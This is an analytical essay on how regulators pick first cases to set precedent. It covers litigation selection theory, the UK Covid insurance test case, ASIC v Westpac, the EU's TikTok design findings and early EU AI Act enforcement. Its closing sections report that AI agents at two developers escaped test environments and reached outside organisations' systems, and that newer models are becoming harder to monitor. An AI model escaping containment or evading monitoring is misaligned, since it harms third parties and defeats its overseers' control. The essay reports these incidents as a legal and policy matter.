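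The study describes the rules for choosing cases but does not measure their results, so it cannot show whether authorities with agendas and criteria bring better first cases. Some countries have also changed their rules since 2020. This gap in the evidence may be growing. In *Competition Law Enforcement at a Crossroad*, Brook and Cseres (2025) note that new powers over digital markets let some authorities intervene without finding that anyone broke the law, often with more discretion over when to do so.

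The Commission once considered precedent when choosing its cases. In 1963 it adopted an internal resolution that gave priority to, among other things, disputes already before national courts. One criterion was a decision's effect "as a precedent for the interpretation and observance of the rules of competition". The Grundig dispute fitted well because a French court was waiting for the Commission's view. That makes it somewhat more likely that the Commission saw the case's wider value when it decided it in 1964. But the resolution had little effect overall because companies were submitting so many agreements for clearance. At the end of 1986 the Commission had 3,522 cases pending, and its next report said it handled complaints and notifications in chronological order unless they were urgent.

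### Why courts see unusual disputes

Even after an accusation, most disputes settle. In *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984), George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued that the disputes that go to trial are not a random or representative sample of all disputes. *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025) explains the model behind this claim and reviews later research on it.

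The model places every dispute on a line according to how badly the defendant behaved. The law fixes a point on that line, and defendants beyond it lose. Both sides know where the point is, but each misjudges the position of its own case a little. They go to trial if the plaintiff is sufficiently more optimistic than the defendant:

P_p − P_d > (C − S) / J

P_p and P_d are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of the chance that the plaintiff will win. J is the amount at stake, C is the two sides' combined cost of a trial, and S is their combined cost of settling.

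Suppose $1 million is at stake and a trial costs $100,000 more than a settlement. The case goes to trial only if the plaintiff's estimate of its chance of winning is more than 10 percentage points higher than the defendant's estimate of that chance. If the plaintiff thinks the case lies exactly on the legal boundary, it estimates a 50% chance. If the defendant places the case one standard deviation lower (a typical error in the model), it estimates a 16% chance. The gap is 34 points, so they go to trial. Now suppose the plaintiff places the case two standard deviations below the boundary, and the defendant again places it one lower than the plaintiff does. Their estimates are 2.2% and 0.1%, so they settle. They disagree about the facts as much as before, but their forecasts differ much less because both expect the defendant to win. Trials therefore include unusually many close cases.

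Klerman and Lee report that this basic point holds in nearly all later models and that a large body of evidence confirms it. Priest and Klein's more famous prediction, that plaintiffs will tend to win about half of all trials, has had only modest support. *The Selection of 13th‐Century Disputes for Litigation* (Klerman, 2012) tests their predictions by comparing settled and litigated disputes in thirteenth-century England, where juries gave verdicts even when the parties had settled. The results fit the predictions, but they also fit two rival models.

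Priest and Klein assumed that both sides had the same amount at stake. If the defendant has more to lose than the plaintiff has to gain, the model predicts that the plaintiff will win fewer than half of the trials, and the evidence partly supports this. A company defending its whole business model against a small fine is in that position. The authority may also have more at stake than the fine, because it wants to use its reading of the law in later cases.

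Regulators also select cases before the bargaining begins. The FTC's privacy norms came largely from violations its staff considered clear, while the courts heard only from the few companies that fought, such as Wyndham, which had been hacked three times. Neither group is representative of an ordinary company's data security.

### From one vivid case to a general rule

*The Trouble with Cases* (Schauer and Zeckhauser, 2010) argues that people tend to treat an unusual case as typical. Such a case would do little harm if everyone treated it as unusual.

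A police officer may stop one driver for going 47 miles an hour, but a speed limit covers everyone on the road, so whoever sets it needs to know how careful drivers behave as well as reckless ones. A court that announces a rule is also making policy for people it has never seen, and needs a representative picture of them.

Litigation does not give courts a representative sample of cases. Schauer and Zeckhauser imagine a tobacco company that settles two dozen lawsuits, accepts the verdict in a dozen more, and appeals the one in which the smoker had seen especially clear warnings and kept smoking after becoming ill. A lawyer for smokers would likewise appeal on behalf of the most sympathetic client. The court also does not see the companies that complied with the law or left the business.

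The judge is then likely to overestimate how common such facts are. People judge frequency partly by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Someone who has just heard about a fatal rattlesnake bite will probably overestimate how many people die from rattlesnake bites compared with how many die from bee stings. A judge who has studied one dispute in detail has a vivid example in mind, and having to decide that dispute also narrows the judge's attention.

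Schauer and Zeckhauser illustrate this with *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). Civil rights leaders placed a newspaper advertisement that criticised officials in Montgomery, Alabama, and got some minor facts wrong. The city commissioner in charge of the police sued for libel, and a jury awarded him $500,000. The Supreme Court overturned the award and required all public officials suing for libel to prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Schauer and Zeckhauser think the Court would almost certainly have written a different rule if it had first heard a more ordinary libel case, such as one in which a newspaper accused a local official of financial misconduct, though they accept that the rule it chose may be a good one.

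A case can have this effect even if the court announces no rule. After a jury made McDonald's pay a customer burned by its coffee, other restaurants heard about the verdict but not about the similar lawsuits that judges dismissed, or the billions of cups that nobody spilled. Schauer and Zeckhauser suspect that coffee became cooler across America, though they give no measurements. A record fine may affect compliance departments similarly.

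Legislators and agencies can make the same mistake when they write rules after a scandal. Many American laws are named after crime victims. The Brady Law on gun sales, for example, is named after President Reagan's press secretary, who was severely injured by a bullet meant for the president, but most gun control aims at professional criminals and domestic violence. Legislators responding to a notorious event almost always write a law that would have covered it, even if later events look different. Schauer and Zeckhauser therefore do not conclude that rulemaking is better than litigation. But rulemakers can look for a wider set of examples before they act, while a court always has one dispute to decide.

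Schauer and Zeckhauser acknowledge the irony that their own argument relies on a few striking examples, which may be unrepresentative. A referee made a similar point and asked whether later decisions might correct the problem. Schauer and Zeckhauser responded by simulating how many new cases a body of past cases would settle. Suppose a securities case depends on how badly the seller misled the buyer and how much the buyer relied on the seller's statements. A past ruling against a seller settles a new case only if the new facts are at least as bad for the seller on both counts. After 100 past cases, fewer than 2% of new ones remain open to argument if only one fact matters. The share is more than 20% with two facts, almost 50% with three, and close to 100% with ten.

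A single first case settles few later ones when many facts matter. Suppose the first defendant loses and its conduct was exactly average on every relevant fact. If the facts vary independently, a new case will be at least as bad on every fact half the time when one fact matters, a quarter of the time when two do, and about once in a thousand times when ten do. Firms and officials nonetheless extend the lessons of first cases to situations those cases cover only partly or not at all. Schauer and Zeckhauser call this the penumbra problem, after the blurred edge of a shadow.

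### A defence of judges

Schauer made much of this argument in a 2006 article, and Sherwin replied that year in *Judges as Rulemakers*. She agrees that deciding one dispute distorts a judge's view of the rest, but thinks two traditional habits partly correct the distortion.

Looking for precedent makes a judge less likely to throw out a good rule because of one awkward set of facts. A judge who wants to abandon a rule because it gives a bad result has to read earlier cases, and will usually find at least one in which the rule worked well.

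When no rule applies, judges look for analogies. Sherwin's example is a dispute over a cave between the owner of the land above it and the owner of its entrance. Earlier courts had given mineral deposits to the owner of the surface, so a court could do the same with the cave. She thinks the search for analogies helps because it makes the judge consider other situations before writing a rule, even though no similarity between caves and minerals settles the question by itself. Analogies also tend to produce narrow rules, so a mistake does less damage.

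Sherwin has no data, and she is uneasy about her own defence. The two habits she defends can carry old mistakes forward, and they work only if judges follow them without much reflection.

Her defence is weakest for first cases, because a judge has no earlier rulings on a new technology and has to rely on rulings about older subjects. That can work well, as when the D.C. Circuit built its *Microsoft* test from a century of monopoly cases. In a settlement, though, no judge looks for relevant precedents.

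### Ooki DAO: a ruling with no opponent

A judge also depends on each side's lawyers to find the precedents and facts that help their client. When the CFTC sued Ooki DAO in California in September 2022, accusing it of running an illegal trading platform, nobody appeared for the defence. A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group that typically makes decisions by a vote of its token holders and does much of its business through software.

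The members had a good reason to stay away. Defending the DAO in court might have identified them as members and exposed them to personal liability for what it had done, as a lawyer at the asset manager Grayscale explained in Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case*.

On 8 June 2023 Judge William Orrick entered a default judgment against Ooki DAO, ordering it to pay $643,542, banning it permanently from trading and ordering its website shut down. The CFTC (2023) called the decision "precedent-setting" because the court held that the DAO was a "person" under the Commodity Exchange Act and so could be liable for breaking it. Other DAOs could face the same argument, although their members had no part in the case.

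The judge found without a trial that the CFTC had alleged enough facts to show that Ooki DAO was an unincorporated association, a category the Act covers, according to Hunton's *CFTC Wins Default Judgment Against Ooki DAO*. In a default, courts generally accept such allegations as true. A defendant who contested the case could have asked whether someone who holds a token but never votes belongs to the association, or how much control the voters had over the software.

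The judge considered criticism in briefs from outside groups before confirming that the CFTC had properly served the lawsuit on the DAO, according to Proskauer's *From Code to Consequence*. But outsiders cannot contest the evidence or appeal as a defendant can. Blockworks notes that a default judgment has limited power as precedent, but lawyers still have to warn DAOs about the decision.

### iTutorGroup: a first in name

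The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces US laws against discrimination at work. In May 2022 it sued iTutorGroup, three companies that hired tutors in the US to teach English online to students in China. The EEOC (2022) alleged that they had programmed their recruitment software to reject older applicants automatically. The companies denied the allegations but settled in August 2023 for $365,000, to be split among more than 200 rejected applicants. Bloomberg Government presented the case as a milestone for AI in its headline, *EEOC Settles First-of-Its-Kind AI Bias in Hiring Lawsuit* (2023).

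The software allegedly rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, according to HR Dive. One applicant was rejected immediately, then got an interview after reapplying about a day later with a more recent date of birth and otherwise identical details. A spreadsheet filter could have made the same decisions, and the EEOC did not need a new reading of the law to object to an explicit age limit.

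Hiring software that learns from past decisions might favour younger people because of patterns in their work histories, even if nobody has given it an age limit. An authority would then face harder questions: how to detect the bias, how large a difference between age groups matters, and whether the employer or the software's supplier is responsible. The settlement resolved none of these, so an employer who relied on it as the first AI hiring case would learn very little about AI.

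iTutorGroup treated its tutors as independent contractors, and the federal law against age discrimination protects only employees, as Akin Gump's *EEOC Settles Over Recruiting Software in Possible First Ever AI Related Case* points out. The company could have argued that the law did not cover its applicants. Because it settled, no judge ruled on whether that law protects people who apply for contract work through automated systems.

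## Choosing a first case on purpose

Regulators sometimes bring a test case because they want a ruling on a general question more than they want to win. The European Commission may have had this aim when it decided against Grundig and Consten, though the evidence is second-hand. More recently, regulators have openly brought test cases in Britain over insurance and in Australia over home loans. To judge their choices, it helps to know which case would be most informative.

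### The most useful case

Callander and Clark (2017), in *Precedent and Doctrine in a Complicated World*, model a high court that can hear only a few cases and lower courts that must decide the rest. The high court learns the right answer to a case only by hearing it. The lower courts estimate the answers to theirs from the nearest decided case on each side.

Suppose a law bans "unfair" obstacles to cancelling a subscription, and the only fact that matters is how many minutes it takes to cancel. Each case has a score, which is positive if the company's process is lawful and negative if it is unlawful. The further the score is from zero, the clearer the answer. The high court has decided two cases. A company that let customers cancel instantly scored +2, and one that made them spend ten minutes scored −3.

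The best guess for a process between the two lies on the straight line joining them. The line drops 5 points over ten minutes, so the expected score of a process that takes p minutes is 2 − 0.5p, which reaches zero at four minutes. Lower courts will therefore allow processes shorter than four minutes and forbid longer ones.

The true scores vary around that line, because there may be a good reason for a slightly longer process. If the variance (a measure of spread) grows by 1 for each minute away from a single decided case, then at p minutes, between decided cases at 0 and 10 minutes, it is p(10 − p)/10. It is zero at the decided cases and peaks at 2.5 halfway between them, at five minutes, where an estimate is typically wrong by about 1.6 points.

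The high court might next hear the four-minute case, where a lower court is as likely to be wrong as right, or the five-minute case, about which the high court knows least. Callander and Clark prove that the best choice lies strictly between them. A mistake does more harm the further the true score is from zero, and a new ruling also improves the estimates for similar cases. A case slightly past four minutes is a better choice because the gap to the nearest decided case is wider on that side, so the estimates there are less reliable. But by five minutes, lower courts get the answer right more often than not.

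With these numbers, the best case to choose is at about 4.35 minutes. Its expected score is −0.17, so the high court should think the process is slightly more likely to be unlawful than lawful. If it turns out to be lawful, with a score of +1, the line from that point to the ten-minute case crosses zero at about 5.8 minutes, and lower courts will start allowing processes they used to forbid.

The closest call is also the most uncertain case only if the two decided cases are equally far from zero, for example at +2 and −2. The model gives an exact tie zero probability, so the best case is almost never the closest call or the most uncertain case. In the minutes example, though, hearing the four-minute case would do about 99% as much good as hearing the best one, and the five-minute case about 98%. A one-minute case would do only about a third as much. A regulator can reasonably avoid cases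 close to what everyone already knows and not worry about finding the exact optimum.

The advice for a new area of law is bolder. If the high court has decided only the instant-cancellation case, Callander and Clark show that it should next pick a case with facts so different that it expects the opposite answer. The boundary between lawful and unlawful then lies somewhere between the two rulings. Callander and Clark also find that when there is only one decided case, a close call is more useful than a "slam dunk", whose facts are further from the boundary and so make it harder to locate. The EEOC's case against iTutorGroup over an explicit age limit was a slam dunk.

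A court can rule narrowly even in a case with bold facts. Callander and Clark suggest that courts should be more willing to rule narrowly when they enter new territory, which fits Gennaioli and Shleifer's finding that biased judges who come later do less damage to a moderate first rule. Callander and Clark also prove that the court eventually stops hearing cases, because each one narrows the gaps until the next is not worth hearing, so some questions never get an answer.

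The model leaves out much of a regulator's problem. Its judges share the same values, see the right answer as soon as they hear a case, and choose their own cases. A regulator has to persuade someone else, and it will lose almost half of the cases it brings near the boundary. When FTC staff declined to bring close privacy cases, they avoided the ones that would have taught companies the most. Real disputes also depend on several facts at once, so one ruling settles less than it does in the model. A regulator can partly make up for this by putting many sets of facts before a court together.

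### Twenty-one insurance policies

The British government's response to Covid-19 in March 2020 closed many businesses, and their owners claimed on their insurance. Most small firms' policies covered interruption only if it resulted from property damage. Some also covered outbreaks of disease or closures by public authorities, but insurers disputed many claims under those policies.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, chose a representative sample of 21 types of policy from eight insurers. It estimated that the outcome might affect 370,000 policyholders, who held 700 types of policy from 60 insurers. The eight insurers agreed to take part under a court scheme for urgent questions of general importance. The FCA argued the policyholders' side, and two groups of policyholders joined the case, according to the UK Supreme Court's *The Financial Conduct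 Authority (Appellant) v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021).

The FCA did not accuse the insurers of breaking a rule, so this was not an enforcement action. But the judges had a similar task, deciding how words written years earlier applied to something new.

The case took only about seven months. It began in June 2020, and a High Court judge and a Court of Appeal judge heard it together, by video, in July. They ruled in September. The appeals skipped the Court of Appeal and went directly to the Supreme Court, which ruled on 15 January 2021. *The Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Limited and others* (2021), by 7KBW, a barristers' chambers that represented one of the insurers, describes the proceedings as the first ever test case.

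Much of the argument was about cause. A typical clause covered losses from any occurrence of a notifiable disease within 25 miles of the business. Insurers argued that the government would have imposed the same restrictions without those local infections, so the infections had not caused the loss. The Supreme Court rejected this and held that every infection in the country before the restrictions was an equal cause of them, so a business needed to show only one case within its policy's radius.

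The insurers had relied on a 2010 ruling that the insurer of a hurricane-damaged New Orleans hotel did not have to pay for losses the hotel would have suffered anyway because of the damage to the rest of the city. The Supreme Court overruled that decision. Lords Hamblen and Leggatt, who wrote the main judgment, had both helped decide the hotel dispute in the insurer's favour, Leggatt as an arbitrator and Hamblen as the judge on appeal. A café owner suing alone would have needed a great deal of money and patience to reach the Supreme Court.

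The High Court had found that 12 of the 21 policy types provided cover. Insurers appealed on 11 of these and lost, and the Supreme Court found that two more types provided cover. The FCA acknowledged that the judgment did not determine how much each business should receive, and that each would still have to check its own policy against the judgment.

The sample was the best part of the design. Schauer and Zeckhauser worry that a judge who has studied one dispute in detail will take it as typical. Here the judges compared 21 wordings side by side and found that some did not cover the pandemic. Insurers outside the case could therefore see where cover stopped as well as where it applied. The FTC's privacy settlements never showed companies where liability stopped.

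### Wagyu and shiraz

Australia's 2009 consumer credit law requires lenders to make reasonable inquiries about a borrower's finances, verify the answers and assess whether the loan would be unsuitable. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the financial regulator, wanted to establish how far lenders must use what they find out.

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) sued Westpac, one of Australia's four biggest banks, in March 2017. Between December 2011 and March 2015, Westpac assessed certain home loans with an automated system, according to Alinea Chambers' *Westpac's position upheld by Full Court of the Federal Court*. The bank estimated borrowers' living costs from a standard benchmark. ASIC considered the benchmark frugal and argued that Westpac had approved loans to people who actually spent more, according to Simpkins (2020), in *ASIC concedes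 to Westpac responsible lending ruling*. ASIC (2020) said it brought the case to get "judicial clarification of a cornerstone legal obligation on lenders".

Westpac first agreed to settle with the regulator, admitting that it had broken the law and accepting an A$35 million penalty, but the Federal Court rejected the deal. In August 2019, after a contested hearing, Justice Nye Perram found that Westpac had not broken the law. He held that a lender "may do what it wants in the assessment process". Lawyers call it the "Wagyu and Shiraz" case, after his remark that someone who lives on expensive beef and wine can cut back to pay for a home.

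A large bank had therefore been willing to pay A$35 million for conduct that a court found lawful after examining it closely. Companies that settle with the FTC or the SEC may sometimes also be paying for lawful conduct. The Westpac case was also the first legal test of the 2009 law, and ASIC lost on both the facts and the law (Utley, 2020, *ASIC's responsible lending appeal dismissed*).

On 26 June 2020 an appeal court upheld the decision by two votes to one and ordered ASIC to pay the bank's costs. Justice Jacqueline Gleeson, one of the majority, wrote that the law's language "does not support the degree of prescription" that ASIC wanted (Hilder and Standen, 2020, *ASIC's appeal against the Wagyu and Shiraz responsible lending decision has failed*). Saville, Burgess and Phua (*Full Federal Court dismisses ASIC's appeal against Westpac*) interpret the ruling as giving lenders leeway in how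 they assess loans. Their firm represented Westpac, but the outcome is hard to read any other way.

ASIC decided against asking the High Court, Australia's top court, to hear the case, because of the extra time this would take during the pandemic's economic slump. It said it would review its recently updated guidance to lenders, and that any change to the law was up to the government and Parliament. Consumer groups, which had shared ASIC's interpretation, demanded an urgent change to the law, according to the Consumer Action Law Centre's *Responsible lending law reform needed urgently*.

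In Callander and Clark's model, losing a case can teach as much as winning one, so by that standard the case was not a failure. Lenders that had been following ASIC's stricter guidance learned whether they had to. But ASIC had staked its whole interpretation on one bank's use of one benchmark, so it could not win in part, whereas the FCA could lose on several policy wordings and still win for most of the policyholders it represented. ASIC also had no power to add the missing requirement to the law.

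### Apps that are hard to put down

The European Commission is trying something more ambitious with a vaguer law. The Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including risks to users' wellbeing (Article 34). They must take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures to reduce them (Article 35), but neither article mentions addictive design.

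On 6 February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design broke these rules. It objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalised feed. It found that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night, and that users could easily dismiss its screen-time tools. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) suggests disabling infinite scroll over time, adding effective screen breaks and changing the feed. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). TikTok could be fined up to 6% of its parent company's worldwide turnover.

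On 10 July the Commission made similar preliminary findings against Meta over Instagram and Facebook. On 6 November it added a finding about the "rabbit holes" in TikTok's feed, which keeps recommending videos about sadness or body image to people who have watched a few. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, reports that an official told journalists the investigation was "addressing a business model", which suggests a deliberate choice. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, thinks it is right to begin with TikTok because it led the industry towards such personalised feeds.

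In *Press-Release Governance* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Julian Morgan argues that the cases are partly symbolic because the findings let the Commission look decisive while several member states consider their own bans on social media for children. A court may not rule for years, and by then few people will still be paying attention. The Commission's final decision against X, which imposed the first fine under the Digital Services Act, came about 17 months after the preliminary findings. At the same pace, the Commission would decide on TikTok's design in mid-2027 and on Meta's at the end of that year, before any appeal.

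Morgan agrees that compulsive use is a serious harm. He objects on legal grounds that a company could not have worked out from the phrase "systemic risks" that it had to turn off autoplay. The Commission could have published guidelines on reducing particular risks, as it did on protecting minors, but it has issued none on addictive design. He expects the courts to count this against the Commission. In the meantime, he argues, the findings pressure companies to offer changes that the Commission might not be able to order.

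The charge of symbolism is hard to test until the Commission finishes a case. It is also hard to reconcile with Morgan's point about pressure, since findings that get companies to redesign their apps would be much more than symbolic. The objection about notice is stronger, but the General Court upheld Google's fine in the Shopping case even though Google objected that the theory was new, so the courts may be less strict than Morgan expects. If the companies offer commitments and the Commission accepts them, a court may never rule on whether the law requires these changes.

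The Commission may also be able to prove only a narrower case than the one it wants. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, examined TikTok's 2025 risk report. In it, TikTok acknowledges that repeated exposure to similar videos can harm people even when each video complies with its rules. Its main safeguard is to avoid recommending too many similar videos in a row, but TikTok does not disclose in the report how many are too many. As evidence that its safeguards work, TikTok cites its removal of videos that broke its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Those figures don't cover the permitted videos that the safeguard is supposed to space out.

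These documents support a solid case that TikTok assessed its risks badly. But a ruling on that ground would settle only what a risk assessment must contain, not whether infinite scroll is unlawful. The French fine against Google similarly left open whether a company may make consent a condition of having an account.

Legislation may settle that question first. On 11 November the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer protection law that would regulate addictive features (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*). *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) describes this proposal and the recently proposed KIDS Act as the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. The EU did something similar when it wrote the Google Shopping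 principle into the Digital Markets Act before the courts had finished with the case. This time the Commission proposed the law before it reached a final decision, so it has less experience to draw on.

### When a deliberate choice works

The FCA had advantages that most technology regulators lack. The insurers agreed to the case, presumably because they also needed to know what they owed, and the judges only had to interpret contracts. TikTok has no similar reason to help the Commission reach a quick ruling. A regulator can still copy parts of the FCA's approach. It can try to agree the basic facts with the company, so that judges spend their time on the law, and it can investigate several designs at once, including some it thinks are probably lawful.

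The agency also needs to avoid a settlement that leaves its legal question unanswered. This is hard because settling gives consumers quick relief and the agency a certain result. In Australia, the judge, not ASIC, kept the case going. An agency could settle over money or past conduct and leave the disputed point of law for the court, if the company has enough at stake to keep arguing.

Publishing an interpretation before suing would also help. Guidelines on addictive design would have taken time, but they would have addressed much of the complaint about notice and given judges a definite reading to accept or reject. The conduct in the case should also be current. By the time the Australian appeal judges ruled, Westpac's loans were more than five years old.

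Finally, a regulator should decide beforehand what it will do if it loses. It might appeal to the top court, rewrite its guidance or ask the legislature for a clearer law, and each of these needs money or political support that may be gone by the time the court rules. An agency that judges its staff by how many cases they win will rarely bring a case that calls for such a plan, because its staff have no reason to propose one with an uncertain outcome.

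## The AI cases already open

The Digital Services Act clearly covers TikTok, but lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers the conduct in the first cases brought under it, which makes those cases less secure. Italy's fine for ChatGPT was overturned because of similar doubts, which are now the main issue in the best-known AI case in Europe.

### The AI Office and its powers

The AI Act became law in August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and go into many products, have had to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as large-scale cyberattacks or loss of control over a model. For the first year, nobody could fine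 developers under the Act for breaching these duties. The European Commission's AI Office began enforcing them on 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

National authorities share the work on other parts of the Act, including its bans on especially harmful practices and the duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine. But the EU has postponed most of the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into products with their own safety laws to August 2028. Until these rules apply, no European authority can use them to answer the questions about hiring software that the iTutorGroup settlement left open. Most of the early cases will have to concern the developers of large models.

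Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the AI Office's powers escalate. It can demand documents and information. If those are not enough, or if the Act's Scientific Panel of independent experts raises an alert, it can evaluate the model and ask for access to the source code. It can then require a developer to comply, reduce a risk or, at the extreme, withdraw the model from the EU market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, a regulation in force since 10 August sets out the procedure, which includes written replies to preliminary findings and access to the Commission's file. Companies accused under competition law have similar rights.

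The Act also allows a case to end without a ruling. A developer can offer commitments to deal with a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding and close the case. Christoph thinks this could be a powerful tool if the Commission uses it early and openly. But closing a case this way would not clarify what "systemic risk" means, and Vestager disliked commitments in competition cases for the same reason.

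Before taking formal action, the AI Office talks to developers informally. The European Commission calls these technical compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where they are not enough. That is sensible with so few staff, but developers who aren't part of a dialogue learn little from it.

The office has more than 140 employees, and just over 40 of them work in its AI safety unit. These figures come from a parliamentary reply by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, reported in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. An office this small can run only a few serious cases at once, so each will probably have more influence on companies it has no time to investigate.

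### The first questionnaires

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers before the office. Two days later, Virkkunen said the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. On 1 September the Commission said it had written to more than 30 companies, a step that AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes as preliminary to any formal investigation.

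Accounts of these requests vary partly because there were two sets, as Henning explains in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. One set asked some developers of the most advanced models how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen said some developers did not get a request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

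The larger set of formal requests was about copyright and went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions. A company that ignores a formal request can expect a second one and then a fine.

The copyright requests have attracted much less attention than the safety ones, but they may produce the first settled reading of a phrase in the Act, "sufficiently detailed." Many developers have published only thin summaries, and some have published none. A fine for publishing nothing would be easy to defend, but other companies would learn almost nothing from it. A decision against a developer that had published a short, vague summary would help clarify how much detail the Act requires.

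Three months before the AI Office's powers began, Christoph set out its choice. It could start with routine questions to every company that had signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, or wait for something to go wrong. Routine questions would expose gaps before they "harden into accepted practice", while waiting would make the office look reactive. In August the office mostly asked questions of its own choosing, though the summer's incidents were already in the news. By October it had also sent a set of requests about the incidents.

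### OpenAI and Anthropic

In July, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had left test environments and reached outside organisations' systems. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026), citing a Euronews report, says the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. News of the requests was out by 9 October, when the Commission convened a special meeting of its Scientific Panel about such incidents.

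Virkkunen told a Dublin summit on 14 October that the AI Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring, but she did not name the two companies that received them. A Commission spokesperson has since named both. By late November the Commission was asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

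The EU has formally done no more than question the companies, although Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes it as already investigating them. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings, which could open that month or in January, according to The Next Web's *EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports* (2026). The spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

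### Whether the Act covers testing

Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes from the Act's scope "any research, testing or development activity" on an AI system or model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model has a similar exception for models in research, development or prototyping. Placing a model on the market means supplying it for distribution or use in the EU for the first time, as part of a business.

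Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape from a test as putting it into service, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The Act's wording supports his view, because it defines putting into service as supplying a system for its first use "for its intended purpose", and no developer intended its agent to break into another organisation.

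Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, is less certain. He told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that there is no clear consensus. He describes the Act as product legislation, built around the moment a company puts something on the market, so it fits badly with a model that has reached real systems without being for sale.

The Commission has offered two answers, which rest on different parts of the law. One is based on a model's effects. An anonymous Commission official told Euronews that the Commission will not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened in OpenAI's case. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory.

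The effects argument fits the exemption's purpose. Legislators could exempt research because they expected it to stay in the laboratory, and that reason no longer applies once a model gets out. The Court of Justice considers a law's purpose as well as its wording. The last sentence of Article 2(8) also excludes testing in real-world conditions from the exemption. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, to gather data about it, and that definition fits an accident poorly.

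The effects argument also has a practical weakness. If a developer's duties begin only when its model reaches a European company, the developer cannot know during the test whether the Act applies. A duty that arises after an escape gives little guidance on how to prevent one. The virus comparison weakens the Commission's argument here, because rules for virus laboratories cover containment.

The Commission also told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce a model's systemic risks applies "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Article 55 supports this by requiring developers to deal with systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. Developers must also notify the Commission when they know that a model will be one of the most advanced, which can happen before release. These provisions would have little effect if every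 duty began on release day.

The two sets of provisions can be reconciled. On one reading, the exemption covers the test itself, but a developer that sells a model in the EU must still have assessed the risks that arose while building it. The Commission could then argue that the escape exposed a poor risk assessment, without having to prove that the escape was illegal. Similarly, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument looks stronger than the one about effects, and it gives developers advance notice.

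The Act is harder to apply to a model that the developer never releases. This matters now because, according to OpenAI's own technical report, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in its incident. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that such models may still fall under the Act. The Act's recitals are introductory paragraphs that guide interpretation but are not binding. According to one of them, a developer's duties should not apply to a model used purely for internal processes, but only if those processes are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A developer that uses an unreleased model to build its next product would have trouble meeting the first condition.

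The companies may also have an argument about timing. They disclosed the incidents in July, and the Commission could not impose fines until August. The duties had applied for a year by then, so the dispute would be over whether the Commission can fine companies for a breach that ended before its power to fine began. The Commission would avoid this problem if a risk assessment was still inadequate in the autumn.

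Two narrower cases are available. One involves an earlier testing incident, in May. Soares reports that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a report the Act required about it. A missing report is much easier to prove than an inadequate risk assessment. But the Commission would still have to show that the duty to report covers testing incidents, so the case would raise the same legal question with simpler facts.

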